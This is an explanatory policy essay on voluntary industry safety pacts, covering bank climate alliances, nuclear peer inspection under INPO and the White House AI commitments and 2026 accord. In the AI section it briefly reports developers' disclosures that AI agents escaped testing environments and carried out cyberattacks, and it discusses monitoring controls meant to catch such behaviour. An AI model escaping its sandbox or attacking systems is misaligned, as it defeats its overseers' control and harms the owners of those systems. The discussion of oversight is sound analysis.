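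Sastry and colleagues reported, in a version of their paper for the European Central Bank, that the banks that committed were disproportionately the largest and those that already lent most to polluting1 industries. Committing also raised a bank's score from agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct. Dirtier chemical companies had also been more likely to join their industry's programme, and joining gave their reputations some protection.

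Three years is arguably a short time to change a loan book, and the alliance's members were aiming for 2030. The study also covers lending in Europe, where the departing American banks do only part of their business, and it was published before they left, so it has no data on what they did afterward. But if joining made no measurable difference to a bank's lending, leaving probably made little difference either.

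### How one exit can empty a pact

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how people's decisions can depend on one another. He imagined a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and called that number the person's threshold. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window unprompted, the second joins because one person is rioting, and this continues until all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

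The same reasoning applies to staying in a pact. Suppose ten firms have promised to test their products, and each is numbered from 0 to 9 by how many others must keep testing for it to continue. Firm 0 would test alone, and firm 9 would test only if all nine others did. While all ten take part, every firm's condition is met, so none has a reason to leave.

Now suppose a buyer who doesn't believe in testing acquires firm 0 and withdraws it from the pact. Each of the nine remaining firms now has only eight others. Firm 9 needs nine, so it leaves too, and each firm still in the pact has only seven others. The table shows what happens next, first with no law and then with a law that requires firms 1, 2 and 3 to test.

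| Firms still in | Companions each firm has | Who leaves next, with no law | Who leaves next, if the law binds firms 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | Firm 9 | Firm 9 |
| 8 | 7 | Firm 8 | Firm 8 |
| 7 | 6 | Firm 7 | Firm 7 |
| 6 | 5 | Firm 6 | Firm 6 |
| 5 | 4 | Firm 5 | Firm 5 |
| 4 | 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Firm 3 | Nobody |
| 2 | 1 | Firm 2 | – |
| 1 | 0 | Firm 1 | – |

Without a law, the pact ends once one firm leaves. The law makes firms 1, 2 and 3 keep testing, but all the others still leave. Firm 4 comes closest to staying, but leaves because it needs four other firms to keep testing and only three do.

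If the law had instead bound firms 7, 8 and 9, which are the quickest to leave, the collapse would never have started, because each firm outside the law needs at most six others to comply and would have had eight. However, legislatures tend to choose which firms to bind by size or location, and they do not know the firms' thresholds.

It also matters who leaves first. If firm 9 had left first, the others would still have had eight companions each, which is enough for all of them, and the pact would have lost only one member. The pact collapses when the most committed firm, firm 0, leaves. But if firm 9 had needed only eight companions, nobody would have followed firm 0 out. A total collapse is therefore poor evidence that most members cared little about the practice.

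Real firms consider which peers have acted as well as how many. A bank pays more attention to JPMorgan Chase than to a small lender, and outside events can quickly change how many peers must act before it follows.

### Politics or peers

Banks might leave an alliance in quick succession because they are copying one another, or because a political threat has made membership unattractive to many of them at once, however many others stay. The timing of the departures therefore does not show which caused them. Some American lawmakers alleged that belonging to the alliance broke antitrust law. Antitrust law had only limited how hard the chemical makers could press one another, but the banks were accused of joining a pact that was itself illegal.

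The first departures look mainly political. Six American banks facing the same lawmakers and the same incoming president might well have left within weeks of one another even if none had known what the others were doing. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, the banks cited antitrust concerns and their existing sustainability commitments. The timing supports the antitrust explanation, although companies have good reason to give a legal explanation for a decision they wanted to make anyway. Each exit may also have hastened the next, since the last large American member would have been a conspicuous target.

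The Canadian and British exits are harder to interpret. These banks do not answer to American voters, which suggests they were copying their peers, but several have large American businesses that the US government could obstruct. Banks with little business in the United States would be a better test of copying. Many members stayed until the vote, so seeing prominent rivals leave was evidently not enough to drive every bank out within nine months. The remaining members loosened the rules and then dissolved the alliance together. Peer departures probably influenced those two decisions more than they influenced the first exits, because without the Wall Street banks, membership carried less prestige and put members at a disadvantage against rivals that had made no commitments.

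A similar pact among investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its activities sooner, in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left, according to ESG Dive (2025). In October it announced it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg reported in *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). The timing of BlackRock's exit is consistent with a cascade, but the other members may have been reacting to the same election rather than to BlackRock.

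## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: operators who inspect one another

American nuclear utilities formed a much stricter pact than the chemical makers' Responsible Care. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country.

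INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order them to shut down. American plants have therefore faced both peer and legal pressure for more than four decades.

### Why utilities wanted each other inspected

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The utilities attempted it because an accident at one operator's plant threatened them all, hence his title. Voters do not distinguish carefully between reactors, and regulators tend to respond to an accident with new rules for everyone. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, recalls that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stalled plans for new reactors in the United States and spurred Germany to close its own. The utilities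 also share liability, because the Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to contribute to compensation after an accident at someone else's plant. The blogger Jack Devanney points out that this makes them one another's insurers.

Some invented figures show why paying for inspections could be worthwhile. Suppose an accident anywhere in the country would cost each utility $1 billion, and inspections cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. Each utility would then save an average of $5 million a year. INPO's actual budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $3.8 million for each of the 26 utilities that then ran reactors.

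But a utility that left INPO would keep most of that benefit, because the others would still have their plants inspected. Shared fate gives an operator more reason to want its neighbours' plants inspected than its own. A shared reputation had not led the chemical makers to inspect one another, and the utilities needed something more to keep everyone in INPO.

### Ratings, chief executives and insurance

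After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were working staff from other companies who joined for that one inspection.

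The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, watching maintenance, training and operators' responses to simulated emergencies. It then took another week or two to write up its findings and review them with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists so that plants would not simply tick boxes. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, after removing the plant's name.

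INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a site graded 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1. Other companies sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant.

These chief executives heard an assessment from people who ran similar plants and had spent two weeks inside theirs, whereas the chemical makers had graded themselves.

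Insurance made it costly for utilities to leave INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants. It had access to INPO's grades and charged less to insure plants with better grades. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. This pressure was coercive, although it did not come from the law, and by 2010 no utility had left.

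One weakness of the arrangement is that INPO's board consists mainly of executives from the companies it inspects, and the public never sees the grades. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether INPO is lenient.

### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

One record of a failing plant did become public. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC with his own reply (Austin 1988).

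INPO's inspectors had found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned earlier than usual the next year, called standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. Peach Bottom kept operating in 1986 with that rating, which by 2010 was supposed to trigger a shutdown. The plant's executives reacted so defensively that Pate wrote the chief executive a separate letter about it.

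The NRC had similar concerns. In June 1986 it fined the utility $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, which it thought reflected a "generally complacent attitude". That November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately. The utility started improvement programmes and reorganised its managers, and INPO raised the grade to 4.

The utility also stationed six General Electric engineers in the control room to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told managers what they were seeing and, when nothing changed, went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office heard on March 24, 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. Witnesses later told the utility that operators had played video games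 and held rubber-band fights, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep.

INPO had understood the plant's culture well before the shutdown, but Pate conceded that the operators' behaviour was worse than the utility had led INPO to believe. Peer inspectors on a two-week visit can see whether managers tolerate sloppy work, but they are unlikely to find a whole shift asleep.

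Even the shutdown did not persuade the executives that they were part of the problem. The utility asked INPO for a panel of industry advisers, then submitted its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In September 1987 executives told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman severely rebuked them. INPO lowered the grade to 5 again. When its inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

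In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the utility to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, so the peers' confidential judgment reached organisations that could withdraw money or permission to operate. Austin resigned on February 3, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group.

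The oil spill commission credited INPO with helping to remove the utility's leaders. How much INPO's letter added is uncertain, because the commissioners had already rejected the utility's account, and Austin claimed that the letter raised no new substantive issues. INPO had warned the utility for more than two years before the shutdown, but headquarters did not change how it ran the plant. The NRC's order then stopped the plant from earning anything, and INPO's inspections gave the board grounds to blame its own executives.

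The NRC also fined the utility $1.25 million, the largest fine in its history (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). The fine was probably small compared with the cost of two idle reactors. In April 1989 the NRC let the plant restart after its staff concluded that the changes had dealt with the "root causes" (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

### The navy, training and licences

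INPO also tried to change what plant staff considered good work. It borrowed heavily from the navy's nuclear programme, where crews lived beside their reactors. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. When Philadelphia Electric needed to convince the NRC that it had changed, it put another veteran of the navy programme in charge of Peach Bottom.

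INPO's standards set out the responsibilities of particular jobs and how the people in them should behave. Inspectors on loan presumably take these standards back to their own plants, along with practices they have seen elsewhere, so professional and peer influence are hard to separate here. INPO also evaluates and accredits utilities' training programmes. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

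The law supports these norms by licensing individuals. Reactor operators need a licence from the NRC, which can act against them as well as their employer. In an NRC staff paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) proposed measures against individual members of the Peach Bottom shifts. An operator who could lose a licence has a personal reason to refuse an improper instruction, and an employer can replace that operator only with someone who also holds a licence.

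Yet the operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom held licences too, and their shift superintendents condoned the sleeping. A licence is therefore little help if the holder's colleagues and supervisors have stopped caring about the standard. The six General Electric engineers did act on professional norms, but they achieved nothing until they went to an agency that could close the plant.

Pate counted the use of the engineers among the utility's mistakes. He thought that monitors outside the normal chain of command weakened managers' responsibility for their own staff, and he advised the utility to keep such measures to a minimum. That may be good advice for a well-run plant, but following it at Peach Bottom would have removed the people who reported the problem.

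### Why better figures do not settle INPO's effect

The industry's performance improved greatly after 1979. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's finding that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that "collective radiation accident rates" were a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The commission probably meant workers' exposure to radiation, which INPO tracks.

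These figures cannot show how much INPO contributed. Every nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so economists cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors. Utilities had a financial reason to improve too, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an estimate by INPO executive Jeff Place. Place gave utility staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

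Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers modelled INPO's effect and found that its work had reduced unexpected shutdowns. Such a model depends on assumptions about what utilities would have done without INPO, which cannot be observed.

### Plants sold to companies that compete

Changes of ownership are a better test of whether the practices last. When several states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The buyers had to earn their profits in a market instead of charging prices set by state regulators, as the utilities had, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

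Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference in differences to compare several measures of safety at plants that were sold and plants that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold plants also generated more electricity. A company that sells power in a market loses revenue whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause these shutdowns.

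Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they considered errors of data and method, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that sales made plants safer is therefore doubtful, but neither side found that safety had deteriorated.

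That result is reassuring about competition but less informative about what would happen if outside pressure weakened, because the new owners still belonged to INPO and needed the NRC's permission to operate. Emergency shutdowns also cost the owner money immediately, while a slowly worsening defect costs nothing until someone stops the reactor to look for it.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had such a defect. Operators of its type of reactor add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and evaporates, the acid left behind can eat through carbon steel.

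In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel's lid found a cavity in the lid beside the nozzle. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the pressurised water. GAO (2004), Congress's audit agency, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

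The industry had known about such cracks for years. French operators had found them in 1991. In 1993 American owners' groups concluded that routine inspections would reveal a leak long before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. Engineers expected any acid on the lid to be dry and mostly harmless, even though tests had shown that acid solutions could corrode steel at about four inches a year. In a clear case of decoupling, Davis-Besse had a programme for learning from events at other plants but did not carry it out effectively.

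The NRC nearly caught the problem in time. After inspectors found more dangerous cracks at another plant in 2001, it asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to examine their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a scheduled shutdown in the spring. The NRC began drafting an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that officials had "strong justification" for the order but wanted to spare the owner the cost, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

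INPO sent utilities a confidential report on the case, which someone leaked to the *New York Times* in November 2002. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO said in the report that the damage came from putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

At Peach Bottom the peer inspectors and the regulator both noticed trouble, and only the utility denied it. At Davis-Besse the industry and the NRC shared a mistaken belief about how acid behaves. Inspectors who come from the industry are likely to know its work better than outsiders do, but also to share its assumptions. A second set of inspectors helps much less when both sets accept the same reasoning.

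Davis-Besse also suggests that safety practices can weaken while every formal pressure remains in place. No law had lapsed and no operator had left INPO, but the owner had a reason to keep the plant running, and the regulator was reluctant to use its power to shut it down.

### What frontier developers share with reactor operators

Peer inspection worked as well as it did partly because the industry had few operators. Twenty-six chief executives could meet in one room and know who was doing badly. Frontier AI developers share this condition, since there are even fewer of them.

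AI developers depend on one another's safety less than the utilities did. A disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, but they do not pay into a joint fund for one another's accidents or own a common insurer that requires inspections. They also compete directly, so a developer that admits a rival's engineers risks giving away its methods. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant.

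No regulator can withhold a licence from American AI developers or shut them down because it has lost confidence in their management, as the NRC can with nuclear operators. Their engineers do not need licences either. The nuclear industry may soon provide evidence of how much regulatory oversight matters, because the NRC plans to reduce plant inspections. Its chairman has justified the plan by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

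Slow technical change is the condition that frontier developers most clearly lack. American plants ran reactors of much the same design for decades, so an inspector's experience at one remained useful at the next, and INPO could visit every two years and find the same machine. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an inspector who returned after two years would have to learn a new system before judging whether its operators ran it well.

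## Two White House agreements with AI companies, 2023 and 2026

The White House obtained safety promises from AI developers under Joe Biden in July 2023 and again under Donald Trump in September 2026. Neither agreement carries a penalty for breaking those promises. Under the deterrence rule, a purely calculating developer would therefore keep only the promises that cost it nothing or earn back what they cost.

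### Eight promises from sixteen companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how far their public documents showed them keeping the commitments. The table lists the eight commitments with the average score for each.

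| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
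| Content provenance | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Society's challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

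Companies had reasons to sign even though the agreement carried no penalties. A company that already tested its models won White House approval for work it was doing anyway. Some may have hoped to influence future law by helping to define responsible conduct before Congress did. The White House had also warned that it would take "decisive action" itself. After seven prominent developers had signed, any other AI company that refused would have stood out.

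The scores suggest that later signatories had weaker reasons of their own to keep the commitments. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, the September group 45%, and Apple scored 13%. Tolbert and Zucker described a similar pattern in American cities' adoption of civil service reform. But Apple signed only five months before the scoring, and some September signatories hardly developed models, so promises to protect models made little sense for them.

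### Scoring promises by what companies publish

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowered its trust and safety team. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, and a company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the promise described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest.

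This method measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guarded its models well but published nothing about it would score zero, while one whose practices didn't match its reassuring documents could score well. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child abuse on its platforms.

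The low score for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is hard to interpret for this reason. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Eleven companies scored zero. (Parts of the paper give a higher average, 23%, only because the researchers' tables give full marks to Palantir, which they also list among the eleven.) A company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves, so silence is weak evidence of poor security. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the others could probably have revealed something.

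The 92% score for content provenance is too high. Many companies had nothing to mark because they made no models that generate sound or images, but they still received all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their overall scores.

Public reporting is the only commitment that companies fulfill by disclosing information. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the results of safety evaluations. A report on capabilities also serves as advertising, so companies would probably have published it without promising to.

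Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump returned to office, so their scores don't measure whether companies kept their promises under the new administration. The scores are a baseline for judging what came later.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they signed the promises, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

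The forum may have improved its members' conduct. It publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and its meetings let staff compare methods. But existing differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't explain the gap at least as easily. The founders trained the most advanced models, the kind the White House mainly had in mind, and could afford large safety teams. The scoring also slightly favoured members, because one of the 30 points was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. All six members earned that point, but only one of the other ten companies did, and this difference accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

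Inflection signed in the first round but did not join the forum, and it scored only 37%. This could reflect a peer effect, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, which could have lowered its score anyway. Amazon and Meta, the last to join, scored lowest of the six members, at 67% each. This could be because membership gradually improved a company's behaviour, or because the keenest companies joined first.

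Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. Economists could judge Responsible Care, the chemical makers' pact, because they had emissions records from before it began. Without earlier scores, members' high scores are poor evidence that the forum changed their practices.

### Government testing after January 2025

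On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This ended a legal duty, in place since October 2023, for developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. The companies' public commitments were in a separate document, which nobody cancelled.

Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had by then agreed to let the government's US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept it open. That September, both companies said they were still working with it, and OpenAI credited the center's testers with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed developers' partnership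 with the center among the "building blocks" of American AI safety policy.

These accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, and they don't show whether the center tested every major model before release. But the two security flaws suggest that the testing was serious. The companies also gain from the arrangement. OpenAI points out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no private company can replicate. A developer unsure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has few other places to ask. The continued testing is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep a promise that only costs them money.

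The White House then began pressing developers again. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) links the order to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models and says it provides for government scrutiny before public release. Developers had gone less than a year and a half without strong White House pressure, and throughout that time they had reason to think it might return.

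### Late and missing reports

Companies published reports on their models less reliably. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and took about three weeks to publish a model card, the customary report on a model's abilities and tests. Google said this was because the release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not signed in 2023, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

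Neither Google nor OpenAI clearly broke the 2023 promise. The version they signed covered only models beyond the existing frontier, which gave OpenAI a reasonable defence, and it set no deadline for Google. A company that wants to publish less can usually find an exception in wording this loose, so the promise can weaken without any company admitting it has abandoned it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile and from which Wang and colleagues adapted their method, covers more companies. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, but the size of the fall is unreliable because the compilers changed their questions and added companies between the two editions. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index also includes questions on matters that the White House promises did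 not cover, such as training data.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, who had led the White House ranking, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. The compilers suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to lead. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may well ask more questions about a model than the public does.

If companies first cut the work that outsiders cannot see, a late report may mean that they had already cut testing. But it can equally mean that testing finished on time and legal review delayed publication. Reports published since January 2026 are weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because a California law now requires large developers to publish them.

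### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had each recently reported that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

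A commentary in the National Law Review sets out the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that managers fix any problems.

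The 2026 accord adds the auditor and the board committee to the 2023 promises. The 2023 signatories agreed to have outside experts probe their models, but not to let anyone assess the companies' own controls. In other respects the accord is less substantial. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or what a board must do about a bad result, and no agency supervises compliance. It also omits the 2023 promise of public reporting and does not require companies to publish the audits. Researchers might therefore find little published material for scoring it as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 agreement.

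The outside audits added to Responsible Care had no discernible effect, probably because they checked procedures and not results. Auditors under the accord would similarly assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A good auditor could still find that a monitoring system had missed half of the suspicious behaviour it was supposed to detect. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to tell the board that the system would be too weak even if it worked as intended.

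The companies were already doing most of what they agreed to, or expected the law to require it. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams. Several states had passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, Illinois required safety audits, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with much the same contents as the accord. The companies may have hoped that a voluntary agreement would delay or soften the bill, but they agreed in the text that "it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time.

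The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Antitrust law may restrict them, as it did the chemical makers. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued the signatories for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

### Deadlines for the winter

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for putting the accord into effect, according to CNA, a Singaporean news organisation. The White House listed SpaceX where the accord had named xAI, and described some of the milestones more firmly than others.

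| Deadline | Milestone | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

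These dates make failure easier to notice. A journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not would struggle to explain why. The internal team is a weaker test, because a company could rename a safety team it already has.

The order of the milestones is odd. Companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what standard to apply. This could work well if auditors help write demanding standards, but it also lets companies choose standards they already meet.

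These milestones all concern setting up controls. Meyer and Rowan would expect even a decoupled organisation to form an internal team, sign a contract and hold a first board meeting. A company delaying or changing a model because of what its auditor found would be better evidence that the controls work.

### Whether a broken promise could be illegal

The accord creates no penalties, but breaking it might violate an older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the companies have exposed themselves to this power by making their commitments public. If a developer claims to have independent audits and does not, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, which would give the government a way to enforce rules that companies adopted voluntarily.

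The commission has enforced loosely defined duties before, without needing Congress to list each required measure. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, it has taken action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues the opposite. Its author negotiated binding agreements with companies for the federal committee that reviews foreign investment. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the author argues that nobody can prove this statement false because it reports an opinion about what should happen. A government lawyer would have insisted on "will" or "shall". The author says the companies used "will" only when agreeing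 to hold regular meetings.

This objection is right about the sentence, but in the full passage, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Deception law also covers the impression a statement leaves, and an ordinary reader would probably conclude that these companies intended to have audits. A company that never hired an auditor but kept advertising its commitment would be taking a real risk.

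Proving that a company had done the job badly would be much harder. The accord calls for "robust" controls, but nobody has said what that means. Two researchers who independently judged whether companies had met each indicator for the 2023 promises agreed in 76% of cases, compared with about half if they had tossed coins. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the promises. A company's lawyers could defend it by pointing to similar ambiguity in the accord.

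The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital buying an AI system might well rely on a claim of independent testing, but someone choosing a chatbot for homework has probably never heard of the accord. Even if it won, the commission might not be able to fine the company immediately, because it usually has to obtain an order first and can then penalise violations of it.

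Deception law is better suited to punishing hidden failures than to making a practice last. If a company openly announced that it would no longer hire auditors, customers would know about the change, and the commission would have little basis for a deception claim. The threat of a lawsuit might also lead companies to make vaguer promises. Cato's analysis adds that a new developer that never signed the accord has no promise to break, unless courts come to treat the four layers as the standard for the whole industry.

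### The commission's inquiry

The commission opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, before the accord was signed, and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the signing. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official said the commission was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Because the inquiry began first, it does not show whether the commission would enforce the accord, but anything the companies say about their new controls could become part of the inquiry.

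On 14 October the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With both marketing and incident records, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

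By early November the commission had brought no case against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. External evaluators may be more cautious about what they write if their reports can draw them into an investigation.

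The inquiry could impose costs even if it doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic announced its plan to go public on the day the commission demanded testimony from the company's executives. In its filing, the company warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Investors may press the company about its safety controls or push it to settle quickly.

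The White House has considerable influence over how the commission uses its powers. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, and the five-seat commission later had only two members, both Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's AI task force. Infobae reports that the task force has ordered AI companies to notify it of safety incidents immediately, which goes further than anything they promised in the accord.

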